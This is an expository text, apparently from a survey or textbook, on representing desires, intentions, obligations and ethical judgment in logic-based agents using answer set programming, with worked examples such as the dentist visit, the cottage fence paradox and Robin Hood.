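A person may want to go to the dentist and believe that going will hurt, yet not want the pain. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) uses this case to argue that beliefs and desires need different rules. It makes sense for an agent to believe whatever it observes, but less sense for it to desire whatever it believes.

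To see what would go wrong, suppose a designer added this rule:

```
wanted(G) :- wanted(F), believed_effect(F,G).
```

An agent that wants its tooth filled and believes that a filling brings pain would now want pain. By the rules for desirable actions, hitting its thumb with a hammer would be desirable, because it adds a wanted state. The agent would refuse a local anaesthetic, because it would remove a wanted state.

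The fault is easy to build into a logic of goals. Dignum and colleagues discuss a common principle, where G stands for "the agent has the goal that" and B for "the agent believes that":

```
( G(φ) ∧ B(φ → ψ) )  →  G(ψ)
```

If φ is "my tooth has a filling" and ψ is "I am in pain", then under this principle a patient who believes that the filling will hurt has pain as a goal. The principle is already a weakened version of one that makes every logical consequence of a goal a goal.

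Broersen and colleagues instead treat each attitude as a component that takes in some statements and puts out others. Their formalism, input/output logic, has a rule called identity that passes every input through to the output, but a designer can leave this rule out for desires. The belief "it will hurt" can then enter the desire component and may trigger desires, such as one for an anaesthetic, without becoming a desire itself. All the standard versions of the logic keep another rule, which weakens outputs, so an agent that desires tea and cake also desires cake. This rule doesn't make the agent desire pain, because the pain follows from a belief about dentists and not from logic alone.

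Desire for a goal therefore has to extend to the means but not to the side effects. The patient needs to sit in the chair to get the filling, so the `means` rule covers sitting there. It does not cover the pain, which results from the treatment and contributes nothing to the filling. Some moral theories rely on this distinction to judge intended harm differently from harm that the agent merely foresees.

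The three rules for desirable actions handle the dentist example badly, however. If pain is `unwanted`, the visit is not desirable, and the agent never goes. Under these rules, a moment's discomfort is enough to exclude any action, whatever the benefit. Avoiding this requires some measure of how much the agent wants each thing.

### From desires to goals

Dignum and colleagues complain that researchers on BDI agents neglected desires. They observe that Rao and Georgeff, in their first report on the BDI model, immediately turn desires into goals. Dignum and colleagues want to keep the two separate because an agent may desire things that are impossible or incompatible with each other. Its goals are what it has decided to pursue, so it should believe that it can achieve them all together.

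Not all goals begin as desires. An agent may adopt a goal because it made a promise, or because a group it belongs to expects certain behaviour. Dignum and colleagues distinguish obligations, which are owed to a particular party and usually carry a penalty, from norms, which belong to a whole society or organisation. They illustrate the difference with a software agent that buys a book for its owner. The agent bids for the book on eBay and asks a broker, El Cheapo, to find a cheap copy. The owner then says the book is urgent, so the agent orders it from Amazon. Moments later the agent wins the auction, and the broker finds a copy too.

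The agent now has three obligations to pay and a budget of $50. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10. Failing to pay on eBay costs no money but damages the owner's public reputation, while letting down the broker causes some hassle.

| Supplier paid | Total cost, with any fee | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | mildest penalties for the broken obligations |
| eBay | $35 + $10 = $45 | the norm that public commitments come first |
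| El Cheapo | $28 + $10 = $38 | the desire to spend as little as possible |

If a program stored only the winning goal, say paying Amazon, it would have no record that the cancellation fee was part of the reason, and it would not reconsider if Amazon waived the fee. In the story, Amazon does waive it. The agent then offers to pay eBay but finds that the seller misdescribed the book, so it can cancel the bid. It buys through El Cheapo and satisfies its desire, its norms and its remaining obligation.

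The example supports storing the reasons for a goal along with the goal. It gives less support to any particular number of categories, and Dignum and colleagues call their own distinction between norms and obligations relatively crude. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* instead sorts motives into desires, goals, intentions and social intentions by how far the agent is committed to an outcome. It starts from rules that list outcomes in order of preference, like Alice's plans for Saturday. Desires include every acceptable outcome, even if the agent could not have them all.

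### What an intention adds

A goal doesn't determine what the agent does next or when it should change its mind. Blount, Gelfond and Balduccini (2015), in *A Theory of Intentions for Intelligent Agents*, answer these questions with 40 axioms in an action language. They treat the agent's intentions as fluents, so actions can change them as they can change the position of a latch. The fluent `active_goal(G)` means the agent intends to achieve G. The fluent `status(M,K)` means the agent has carried out the first K steps of activity M, where an activity is a goal and a plan for reaching it. A status of 0 means the agent has committed to the plan but has not taken the first step, and −1 means the activity is inactive.

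Four of the axioms, slightly simplified, are:

```
select(G) causes active_goal(G)
start(M)  causes status(M,0)
stop(M)   causes status(M,-1)
-active_goal(G) if G
```

The agent's controller, such as an owner or a boss, performs `select`. The agent performs `start` and `stop`, which change only its state of mind. The last axiom makes a goal inactive once the agent achieves it. Both fluents are inertial, so no special rule is needed for an intention to persist until something changes it.

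At each step the agent interprets what it has observed, determines its intended action, attempts it and observes the result. The intended action depends on the situation:

| Situation | Intended action |
|---|---|
| The current plan may still reach the goal | take the plan's next step |
| The agent has achieved the goal, or the controller has withdrawn it | stop the plan |
| The agent no longer expects the current plan to reach the goal | stop the plan |
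| The agent has a goal but no current plan for it | start a plan |
| None of these, or no plan would work | wait |

Blount (2013), in *An Architecture for Intentional Agents*, adds that the agent starts a plan with as few physical actions as possible. His running example has four rooms in a row. Bob is in room 1, John is in room 3, and the door between rooms 3 and 4 is unlocked. Bob's boss asks him to meet John, and Bob makes a two-step plan, to go to room 2 and then to room 3. While Bob is on his way to room 2, he sees John move to room 4. The theory then produces this run:

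| Time | Bob | John | Current plan | Bob's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | room 1 | room 3 | none | start plan 1 |
| 2 | room 1 | room 3 | plan 1, no steps done | go to room 2 |
| 3 | room 2 | room 4 | plan 1, one step done | stop plan 1 |
| 4 | room 2 | room 4 | none | start plan 2 |
| 5 | room 2 | room 4 | plan 2, no steps done | go to room 3 |
| 6 | room 3 | room 4 | plan 2, one step done | go to room 4 |
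| 7 | room 4 | room 4 | plan 2, both steps done | stop plan 2 |

Bob's goal of meeting John is active from time 1 to time 6. At time 3 the next step of plan 1 is still executable, because nothing prevents Bob from entering room 3. He stops because John has moved, and the plan would now leave him in room 3 with John next door. The goal is still active, so Bob looks for another plan at time 4. At time 7 he has met John, and the goal is no longer active.

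If the boss had withdrawn the request at time 3, Bob would also have stopped plan 1, but then waited instead of starting plan 2. If John had walked towards him and met him in room 2, Bob would have stopped there without carrying out the second step of his plan.

Blount also considers a case in which Bob does not know where John went. As Bob is about to set out, he hears that John has left room 3, so John must be in room 2 or room 4. Bob carries on because he needs only one possible state in which his plan succeeds, and it still works if John is in room 2. When he finds room 2 empty, he concludes that John is in room 4 and makes a new plan. This optimism does little harm in a corridor, but for an action that the agent cannot undo, a designer might require the plan to succeed in every state the agent considers possible.

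Bob never gives up a goal on his own initiative. If John locked himself in a room that Bob could not open, Bob would wait, with the goal still active, until circumstances changed or the boss withdrew the request. The controller supplies Bob's goals one at a time, so his own desires play no part. This fits Dignum and colleagues' remark that people intend things they do not desire, such as working through the weekend to finish a paper. But an agent with several desires needs a separate procedure to turn them into goals, and Blount, Gelfond and Balduccini leave agents with several intended goals to future work.

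Blount and colleagues report successful tests only on simple examples. *Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* provides some evidence from robots, in trials that included a Baxter robot moving objects on a tabletop and a wheeled robot moving objects around an office. Planning and execution were more reliable and took less computation than with an architecture that did not reason about intentions. The theory can also help a program interpret someone else's behaviour, and *An Application of ASP Theories of Intentions to Understanding Restaurant Scenarios* (2018) applies it to stories about restaurants.

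### How much the agent wants it

With yes-or-no desires, an agent that wants two things and can have only one has no basis for choosing between them. It also cannot weigh a benefit against a cost, which is why the patient stayed away from the dentist. Weak constraints can express both. In this program, a rule with braces and no numbers lets the solver include the atom or leave it out:

```
{ visit }.
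{ anaesthetic } :- visit.
filled :- visit.
pain   :- visit, not anaesthetic.
:~ not filled. [8@1, filling]
:~ pain.       [3@1, pain]
```

The words after the levels make each penalty a separate entry.

| Choice | Tooth filled? | Pain? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay at home | no | no | 8 |
| visit without anaesthetic | yes | yes | 3 |
| visit with anaesthetic | yes | no | 0 |

The solver chooses the visit with the anaesthetic. If the dentist has no anaesthetic left and the designer deletes the second line, the agent still goes and accepts the pain. Nothing in the program makes pain desirable, and the agent avoids it when it can. If the weight on pain were 10 instead of 3, the agent would stay at home when there was no anaesthetic.

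Ranking the desires avoids choosing such numbers. Dastani and van der Torre give each agent an ordering of its desire rules and compare decisions by the desires they leave unfulfilled. They first set aside the desires that both decisions leave unfulfilled. The decision that leaves the strongest of the remaining desires unfulfilled is worse, however many weaker desires the other leaves unfulfilled.

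In their approach, a conditional desire counts as unfulfilled only when its condition holds, so an agent may prefer to keep the condition from arising. Suppose a woman would like a dog and has a stronger desire that, if she has a dog, she has a garden for it. She has no garden. In a program, the two desires go on different levels:

```
:~ not dog.         [1@1]
:~ dog, not garden. [1@2]
```

She has a penalty at level 1 without a dog and at level 2 with one. The solver compares level 2 first, so she doesn't get a dog. If both desires were plain facts of the form `wanted(dog)` and `wanted(garden)`, the program could not express that the garden matters only because of the dog.

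Dignum and colleagues object to putting all motives on a common scale with fixed weights, because the importance of a desire changes with the situation. Gaining $10, for instance, matters less to someone with a high income. The objection is sound, but a logic program can compute the weight too:

```
weight(8) :- low_income.
weight(1) :- high_income.
:~ not gain_ten_dollars, weight(W). [W@1]
```

The designer must still decide how the weight depends on income, and poorly chosen numbers can make the agent tolerate too much to satisfy a desire. Rankings carry the same risk, and *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* recommends restricting the agent's degree of morality in many applications so that a robot's goal cannot override its safety values.

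## Permissions and obligations as rules that can be broken

Suppose that the solver may choose the household robot's actions, as it chose them for the suitcase. The designer can then forbid the pills with a constraint:

```
:- do(fetch_pills).
```

Or she can let the program derive the prohibition and mark any breach of it:

```
-permitted(fetch_pills).
violation(A) :- do(A), -permitted(A).
```

The constraint discards every answer set in which the robot fetches the pills. The constraint that kept the other agent from opening a latch without its key has the same effect, so the answer sets alone do not show whether fetching the pills is forbidden or impossible. The derived prohibition instead keeps those answer sets and adds `violation(fetch_pills)` to them.

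The difference matters when someone breaks the rule. Suppose a visitor overrides the robot's controls, and the robot fetches the pills and logs `do(fetch_pills)` as a fact. With the constraint, the program has no answer set, so it gives no conclusions about what to do next. If the prohibition is derived instead, further rules can use the violation, for instance to make the robot tell the nurse.

Breakable rules also matter when every option is forbidden. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, test their method on a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Sometimes he is cornered between two edible ghosts and has to eat one. A hard constraint against eating ghosts would leave the program without a move, while a breakable prohibition lets it pick the least bad one.

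One program can penalize violations of some rules and rule out violations of others. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that draws up hospital rosters. If a policy requires three nurses on a night shift, a roster with only one breaks the policy and incurs a penalty, but it is still an answer set. A roster with no nurse on that shift violates a constraint, so it is not an answer set.

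Deriving the prohibition gives the designer more freedom. She can add `:- violation(A).` to the program if she never wants the robot to break a rule, and remove it when she wants to use the same rules to judge what a robot or a person has already done.

### A language for policies

Michael Gelfond, who helped to define answer sets, and Jorge Lobo published the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) in 2008. A designer first describes actions and their effects in an action language. She then writes a policy, which determines what the agent may and must do in each state. Tummala and Inclezan list the forms that its statements can take, including these:

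```
permitted(e) if cond
-permitted(e) if cond
obl(h) if cond
-obl(h) if cond
d: normally permitted(e) if cond
prefer(d1, d2)
```

Here `e` is an action and `h` is either an action or its negation, so `obl(-e)` requires the agent not to do `e`. Putting "normally" before any of the first four forms turns a strict rule into a default, which has a label such as `d` and may have exceptions. The statement `prefer(d1, d2)` disables the default `d2` whenever the condition of `d1` holds. A strict rule overrides any default that conflicts with it.

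Obligations can make the household robot act, whereas the moral condition in its program could only prevent actions. With the rule `do(A) :- obl(A), executable(A).` and an obligation to fetch water for a thirsty patient, the robot brings the water even though nobody has marked this as desirable.

A self-driving car has to stop at a location if pedestrians are crossing there. In AOPL, with `r(L)` as the label for the rule at location L, this becomes:

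```
r(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
```

The translation into answer set programming splits such a rule into its parts. A simplified version looks like this:

```
head(r(L), obl(stop(L))) :- location(L).
holds(r(L)) :- pedestrians_are_crossing(L).
obl(A)      :- holds(R), head(R, obl(A)).
violated(R) :- holds(R), head(R, obl(A)), not do(A).
```

For a car at location 4, the program derives the following:

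| Situation | `holds(r(4))` | `obl(stop(4))` | `violated(r(4))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is crossing and the car drives on | no | no | no |
| People are crossing and the car stops | yes | yes | no |
| People are crossing and the car drives on | yes | yes | yes |

The obligation depends on the pedestrians, not the car, so it is the same in the last two rows. A constraint requiring the car to stop would discard the situation in the last row. Because each rule has a label, the answer set also identifies which rule the car broke.

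Defaults need more care, because they can clash. In the traffic rules of Tummala and Inclezan, a car may normally go through a green light, but it normally may not exceed a speed limit below 55 mph by more than 5 mph. Suppose a car approaches a green light at 20 mph over such a limit. With `speeding` for the excess speed, the two defaults become:

```
permitted(go)  :- green, not -permitted(go), not off(green_rule).
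-permitted(go) :- speeding, not permitted(go).
off(green_rule) :- speeding.
```

The last line comes from a `prefer` statement that ranks the speed rule above the green-light rule. The program then has one answer set, in which the car is not permitted to go. Without the line, it would have two, one with `permitted(go)` and one with `-permitted(go)`, as with the agent that had to choose a literature database.

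Gelfond and Lobo call a policy consistent if its program has an answer set in every state, and categorical if it has exactly one. Tummala and Inclezan consider only categorical policies, arguing that an ambiguous policy usually has a flaw in its design. It is reasonable to assume a categorical policy for traffic rules written by a single office, but harder for a robot that must obey a hospital, an insurer and a patient's family.

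### Permitted, forbidden or not mentioned

With a categorical policy, every single action falls into one of three classes:

| Class | What the program derives | Example at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| strongly compliant | `permitted(e)` | driving through a green light at a legal speed |
| underspecified | neither | switching on the radio |
| non-compliant | `-permitted(e)` | rolling past a stop sign |

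For the household robot, opening the safe was an underspecified action, so the condition `not -permitted(A)` allowed it and `permitted(A)` did not.

If two defaults conflict and no `prefer` statement resolves the conflict, the action belongs to none of the classes, because one answer set contains `permitted(e)` and another contains `-permitted(e)`. Simultaneous actions can cause a similar problem. Tummala and Inclezan define a combination of actions as non-compliant only if the policy forbids every action in it, so rolling past a stop sign while doing something permitted does not count as non-compliant. Counting violations for each action separately is safer.

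An agent complies with its obligations if it does everything it must do and nothing it must refrain from. AOPL tests this separately from compliance with permissions, which can produce strange results. Suppose the light is green while people are crossing. The program derives both `permitted(drive(4))` and `obl(stop(4))`, so a car that drives is strongly compliant with the permissions but breaks an obligation. To correct this, the designer can add a strict rule that driving is not permitted while people are crossing, which overrides the default for green lights.

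A policy can also make the same action both obligatory and forbidden, which researchers call a modality conflict. Suppose another rule forbids cars to stop on railway tracks, and people are crossing the road just beyond a level crossing. The program then derives `obl(stop(4))` and `-permitted(stop(4))`. It still has an answer set, because these are different atoms, but the car breaks a rule whether it stops or drives on.

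A designer can link the two notions by adding these statements for each action:

```
-permitted(e) if obl(-e)
obl(-e) if -permitted(e)
```

The car then has an obligation to stop and an obligation not to stop, so it can't comply with both. This lets the designer find the conflict with a single check for opposite obligations, but doesn't resolve it. She can then decide whether the policy contains a mistake or the car really faces a dilemma.

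### The cottage fence

A contrary-to-duty obligation arises only once somebody has broken another obligation. For example, a person who damages a borrowed book should pay for it. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations cause trouble for logics of duty. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot later devised an example with rules for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
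- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic. The formula Op means that p is obligatory, and it is true if p holds in every ideal world. Obligations cannot conflict in this logic, and if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. Suppose an inland cottage has a fence. With f for "there is a fence" and w for "there is a white fence", the logic yields a contradiction:

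```
1. O¬f             there must be no fence
2. f → Ow          if there is a fence, it must be white
3. f               there is a fence
4. Ow              from 2 and 3
5. Ow → Of         because a white fence is a fence
6. Of              from 4 and 5
7. ¬(Of ∧ O¬f)     obligations cannot conflict
```

Lines 1 and 6 contradict line 7. Since anything follows from a contradiction, every action becomes obligatory. Most people would easily conclude that the owner has broken a rule and should at least paint the fence white.

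The fence should not be there even after it is up, so we can't solve the problem by saying that the prohibition lapses at that point and the obligations apply at different times. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case that timing can't solve. There ought to be no dogs, and if there are dogs, there ought to be a warning sign. Both rules apply for as long as a dog is there.

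An inland owner who puts up a white fence still breaks the prohibition, so the rule that the fence must be white is a contrary-to-duty obligation, not an exception. Hatschka and colleagues stress this difference. The seaside rule is a true exception, since the owner of a seaside cottage breaks no rule by putting up a fence and may paint it any colour. A program for these norms should therefore require any inland fence to be white and still count it as a breach, but should allow a seaside fence of any colour.

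### Constraints that switch off

Gupta and colleagues represent obligations as constraints. They start from an old philosophical puzzle about norms, which people can obey or break but which do not seem to be true or false. A constraint suits this view because it is a test for answer sets and not a statement within them. To allow for breaches, they write the prohibition as a self-defeating rule:

```
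fence :- not -fence, not fence.
:- fence, not white.
```

The upper rule works like `p :- not p.` unless the program establishes `-fence` or establishes `fence` in some other way. If we add `fence.` as a fact and let the solver choose the colour, the only answer set is {fence, white}. The breach removes line 1 of the derivation above, so the contradiction disappears.

But breaking the prohibition also removes the record of it. The answer set {fence, white} would be the same if fences were legal and only had to be white, so an inspector could not tell from it that the owner owes a fine. The answer set also does not distinguish a fence that is white from one that ought to be white.

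Using the same atom for a duty and its fulfilment can lead to wrong conclusions. In another example from Gupta and colleagues, people who are required to wear a hazmat suit must evacuate when the alarm goes off. The program contains these constraints:

```
:- hazmat, alarm, not evacuate.
:- hazardous_area, not hazmat.
```

The upper constraint applies to anyone who wears a suit, whether or not they have to. If an employee tries one on in a safe storeroom and the alarm goes off, the program requires her to evacuate, although the norm does not.

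The encoding of permissions is also odd. Permission to park becomes the constraint `:- -park.`, which discards every answer set in which the driver is known not to park, even though an agent should be free not to take a permitted action.

Gupta and colleagues show how a designer can record a breach by naming it. In their longest example, Jones borrows a car and has to return it by noon. If he falls ill at eight o'clock and returns it at two in the afternoon, the answer set contains `fail_to_return_by_noon`. The program derives this atom from his illness, so if Jones were healthy and returned the car late, nothing would support the atom and the program would have no answer set. The method handles breaches whose causes the designer has foreseen, but an agent that monitors other people also needs to recognise a breach without an excuse.

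### Duties as separate conclusions

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to weaken line 7. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, use three separate atoms for each property: one for the property itself, one for its being obligatory and one for its being forbidden. Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, turn this logic into a tool that extends clingo, a popular solver for answer set programs. For an inland cottage with a fence, the program is:

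```
&forbidden{fence}.
&obligatory{white_fence} :- &violated_prohibition{fence}.
&obligatory{fence} :- &obligatory{white_fence}.
fence.
```

The answer set contains the fence, its prohibition and the duty to have a white fence. Since a white fence is a fence, it also contains a duty to have a fence, so the fence is both forbidden and obligatory. The program accepts this because it replaces line 7 with a weaker constraint:

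```
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

Here `ob(P)` means that P is obligatory, `fb(P)` that it is forbidden, and `h(P)` that it holds. The constraint discards an answer set containing both `ob(P)` and `fb(P)` only if the program has not established whether P holds. While the owner is deciding whether to put up a fence, contradictory instructions would leave her without guidance. Once the fence is up, she has broken one of them, and the conflict no longer affects that decision.

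Because the prohibition survives the breach, other rules can refer to it:

```
&obligatory{pay_fine} :- &violated_prohibition{fence}.
```

If the breach removed the prohibition, it would also remove the grounds for the fine, and this rule would never apply. Logicians call this the drowning problem.

For the seaside rule, the designer turns the prohibition into a default and adds a permission:

```
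&default_prohibition{fence}.
&permitted{fence} :- sea.
```

Cabalar and Moar ran this version for a seaside cottage with a fence. The output contained the permission to have a fence, but no prohibition on fences and no duty to have a white one. That duty applies only when the prohibition is violated, so removing the prohibition also removes the duty, and the designer does not have to mention the sea again in the rule about white fences.

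The tool also distinguishes violated obligations from unfulfilled ones. If a citizen must pay taxes, the obligation is violated when the program derives `-pay`, and unfulfilled whenever the program cannot derive `pay`. A tax office might send a reminder when the obligation is unfulfilled and impose a fine only when it is violated. The simplified program for the self-driving car above lacks this distinction, so it treats the lack of a recorded stop as a violation.

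Norms should also guide an agent before anything has happened. Suppose that fences are forbidden, that an owner with a fence must put up a street mailbox, and that an owner without a fence must not. If the mailbox rules depend only on facts, they don't apply while it is unknown whether there is a fence. Cabalar and colleagues define a conditional obligation that applies either when its condition holds or when the condition is itself an obligation that nobody has violated. Under this definition, mailboxes are forbidden because fences are, but if someone builds a fence, a mailbox becomes obligatory.

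The weaker constraint can miss contradictions in the rules. Suppose the last cottage norm requires a seaside cottage to have a fence, while the prohibition has no exceptions. The program then has no answer set, which alerts the designer to the contradiction. But if someone adds `fence` or `-fence` as a fact, the program passes the check, although the rules still contradict each other. It is therefore better to test the rules before adding facts about anyone's conduct. Deolingo has an option that turns the check into a weak constraint and identifies the property that is both obligatory and forbidden.

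A designer can also create new conflicts by adding plausible rules, such as the rule that if fences are forbidden, white fences are too. Once there is a fence of unknown colour, a white fence would then be both obligatory and forbidden, and the program would have no answer set. Cabalar and colleagues avoid this by extending the prohibition of fences to white fences only as long as nobody has broken it.

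Deolingo adds its operators to ordinary answer set programs, so a programmer could add regulations to an existing hospital scheduler without rewriting it. Other tools use answer set programming to run a separate language for norms. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) does this for a logic that already had its own theorem prover.

### Duties that cost something to break

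Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints. In their method, the solver guesses which actions the agent performs and which of them are obligatory or forbidden, and it tries to satisfy as many norms as possible. For the inland cottage, a shortened version of the program is:

```
act(fence).  act(white).
o(X)  | -o(X)  :- act(X).
f(X)  | -f(X)  :- act(X).
do(X) | -do(X) :- act(X).
do(fence) :- do(white).

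:- o(X), -do(X).
:- f(X), do(X).
:~ o(X). [1@1, o, X]
:~ f(X). [1@1, f, X]

:~ -f(fence).            [1@2, no_fence]
:~ do(fence), -o(white). [1@2, white_fence]
```

The atoms `o(X)` and `f(X)` mean that X is obligatory or forbidden, and the vertical bar means "or". The constraints allow an answer set to contain an obligation only if the agent fulfils it, and a prohibition only if the agent respects it. The penalties at level 1 keep the solver from adding unnecessary norms. The last two lines contain the actual norms, which penalise an answer set that lacks the right prohibition or obligation.

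If nothing is known about a fence, the best answer set contains `f(fence)` and `-do(fence)`, with no penalty at level 2. If we add `do(fence).` as a fact, no answer set can contain the prohibition, and this adds a penalty of 1 at level 2, which records the breach. The solver can still avoid the other penalty by including both `o(white)` and `do(white)`, so the agent has a duty to have a white fence and fulfils it. The contradiction does not arise because line 1 is gone, as in the approach of Gupta and colleagues.

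The seaside exception takes more work than in deolingo. The duty to have a white fence depends on the fence itself rather than on a violated prohibition, so, as Hatschka and colleagues point out, the designer has to add the condition `not sea` to both norms. In a long rule book, a designer could easily forget to repeat an exception in every norm that depends on it.

Tying duties to conduct is useful when a duty allows alternatives. Suppose a guest must bring dessert or salad and brings salad. In the approach of Hatschka and colleagues, the only optimal answer set contains a duty to bring salad, which she has fulfilled. The logic behind deolingo turns an obligation to do one thing or another into "one is obligatory or the other is obligatory", so it also allows an answer set in which dessert was obligatory and the guest failed in her duty.

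A brown fence, which breaks both norms, shows the disadvantage of the tie. The table compares what the three approaches derive for an inland cottage:

| Approach | White fence | Brown fence |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | the fence and its colour, with no norms | no answer set |
| Cabalar and Moar | violated prohibition, fulfilled duty to have a white fence | violated prohibition, violated duty to have a white fence |
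| Hatschka and colleagues | duty to have a white fence, penalty of 1 | no duties or prohibitions, penalty of 2 |

If the fence is brown, only deolingo derives that it ought to be white, which is what the owner needs to know. In Hatschka and colleagues' approach, the penalty shows that something is wrong, but the program contains no duty that the owner is failing to meet. A designer can combine the two ideas by deriving violations explicitly and minimising them with a weak constraint, as Merhout and Inclezan do for their hospital rosters.

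In the vegan Pac-Man games, the program of Hatschka and colleagues checked the moves of an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). The agent ate about 31 ghosts per thousand games, compared with 43 for an earlier system based on defeasible deontic logic. It also won slightly more often and needed 6.7 seconds on average instead of 10.1. In a "vegetarian" variant, where only one of the two ghosts was forbidden, it won 90.6% of its games, while the earlier system won 94%. Hatschka and colleagues suspect that their agent lost games rather than eat the forbidden ghost.

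These results show that the method is fast enough for a simple game, but the Pac-Man norms were hard to write. To keep the hero from eating ghosts, Hatschka and colleagues had to forbid specific moves for specific ghost positions. They expect more trouble with duties to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, because the agent must never wet the child and may also have to keep her indoors when it is about to rain. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) extends the logic behind deolingo to norms that involve time.

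### Obligations as goals

Robert Kowalski and Ken Satoh argued in 2018 that a program can represent obligations without any special operator. They treat personal wishes, social norms, orders from an authority and physical limits all as goals, or conditions that an outcome must satisfy. A norm that people can break becomes a goal with two alternatives. For example, a rule against fences becomes the goal that either there is no fence or the situation is less than ideal, and outcomes without a fence are better. Something is obligatory if it holds in all the best outcomes.

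Kowalski and Satoh use abductive logic programming, in which the solver looks for assumptions that would satisfy the goals. We can approximate their treatment of the fence with weak constraints:

```
{ fence }.
{ white } :- fence.
bad(1) :- fence.
bad(2) :- fence, not white.
:~ bad(N). [1@1, N]
```

Having no fence carries no penalty, a white fence carries a penalty of 1, and a fence of another colour carries a penalty of 2. The best outcome therefore has no fence, but if a fence is already there, the best remaining outcome has a white one. Both norms follow from this single ranking, and no contradiction arises, because the program contains no statements about what is obligatory. The ranking can also settle conflicts between norms, and a designer does not have to learn a deontic logic.

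The idea resembles an older proposal by the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who defined an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction. Gupta and colleagues repeat the common objection that some duties, such as being kind to strangers, carry no sanction. This objection has less force against Kowalski and Satoh, because a situation can be less than ideal without involving punishment.

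The greater difficulty is that a duty and a wish have the same form. Suppose fences are legal, but the owner of a cottage dislikes them and finds coloured ones especially ugly. Encoding her preferences gives exactly the program above. If she puts up a fence anyway, for example to keep out goats, the program derives `bad(1)`, just as it would if she had broken the law. This result does not show whether she owes a fine or has merely put up with something she dislikes.

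The definition of "obligatory" has the same problem. If a man's only goal is to drink coffee, he drinks coffee in all the best outcomes, so by this definition drinking coffee is obligatory for him. Few people would accept this, unless "obligatory" just means "the best thing to do given his goals".

A designer can avoid these results by replacing `bad(1)` with `breach(1)` for a norm and `dislike(1)` for a preference. Hatschka and colleagues warn that such auxiliary symbols strongly influence the ranking in Kowalski and Satoh's encodings and must be used with care, and that the approach offers no systematic way to define the preferences. The labels also make the encoding less simple, because the program again needs separate rules for what the agent wants and what it ought to do.

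## A worked architecture: the ethical judgment process

Kowalski and Satoh give duties and wishes the same form, but the ethical judgment process of Cointe and colleagues has separate rules for them. The agent combines the two only when it applies an ethical principle. It can use the process to choose its own action or to judge what another agent has done. Cointe and colleagues illustrate the process with an answer set program about Robin Hood. *Software*, the download page of their research project ETHICAA, lists the program as a toy problem for the solver DLV.

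### Six functions

The process consists of six functions:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| situation assessment | the state of the world | beliefs and desires |
| desirability evaluation | desires, action descriptions | desirable actions |
| capability evaluation | beliefs, action descriptions | executable actions |
| moral evaluation | beliefs, desires, action descriptions, value supports, moral rules | moral actions |
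| evaluation of ethics | the three sets of actions, ethical principles | a yes or no for each action under each principle |
| judgment | these answers, an order of preference among the principles | rightful actions |

An action description is a pair of conditions and consequences. The moral evaluation does not take the set of desirable actions as input, so wanting to do something doesn't make it moral unless a moral rule refers to that desire.

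The last three functions follow a distinction from moral philosophy. A theory of the good classifies actions as good or bad, while a theory of the right picks out the acceptable action among those available. *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), a longer French version of the work, illustrates the difference with the starving orphan. If he could get the apple honestly, stealing it would no longer be right, although theft would be just as bad as before.

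Cointe and colleagues contrast their model with an approach in which values matter only as sources of emotion, and an agent compares plans by the emotions it expects from them. They argue that an agent must be able to distinguish its desires from its moral motives, and that it may have to explain how it reconciled them. If a program recorded only that giving money to a beggar would feel good, the record would not show whether the agent gave out of generosity or because it liked the beggar.

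### Value supports and moral rules

The theory of the good has two parts. A value support links an action in a given situation to a moral value:

```
⟨ ⟨give(α), {poor(α)}⟩, generosity ⟩
⟨ ⟨tell(α,φ), {φ}⟩, honesty ⟩
```

Giving to an agent α supports generosity if α is poor. Telling α that φ is true supports honesty if the speaker believes φ. One value may have several supports. Honesty, for example, can also require a speaker to correct someone who believes the opposite of φ.

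A moral rule then attaches a valuation to an action or a value:

```
⟨ {human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral ⟩
⟨ {liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good ⟩
```

The underscore matches anything in its place. The upper rule therefore makes the action of killing a human immoral, whatever values it supports, while the lower rule rates the value "honesty towards a liar" as quite good, whatever action supports it.

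Because of this division, two agents can share the rule that generosity is good and still disagree about what counts as generous. A designer can also write different kinds of moral theory in the same notation. General rules about values suit virtue ethics, while a professional code consists mostly of rules about particular actions, such as the rule that journalists must refuse favours to advertisers.

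The valuations can come from a short list, such as moral, amoral and immoral, or from a continuous scale. In the French version, "amoral" means that an action is morally neutral for the agent, which differs from the agent having no rule about it. A robot could use this distinction to ask its owner about actions its rules do not cover, without also asking about every neutral one.

### Robin Hood's choice

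Robin Hood can give to people, court them, tax them, steal from them or simply wait. He believes that Paul is poor, that Prince John is rich and that he himself is not poor. Peter must be rich too, to judge by the results. Robin Hood wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone who is rich. In a shortened notation, where A does X to B, the main rules for giving and stealing are:

```
possible(A,give,B) :- agent(A), agent(B), A != B, not poor(A).

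desirable(robin,steal,B) :- agent(B), rich(B).

generous(A,give,B)   :- agent(A), agent(B), A != B.
-generous(A,steal,B) :- agent(A), agent(B), A != B.

moral(A,X,B)  :- generous(A,X,B), poor(B).
-moral(A,X,B) :- -generous(A,X,B), poor(B).
```

The last line is a reconstruction, because the paper gives no rule for immoral actions. Its program classifies taxing Paul as immoral, but not robbing the rich, so the rule must concern ungenerous acts towards the poor.

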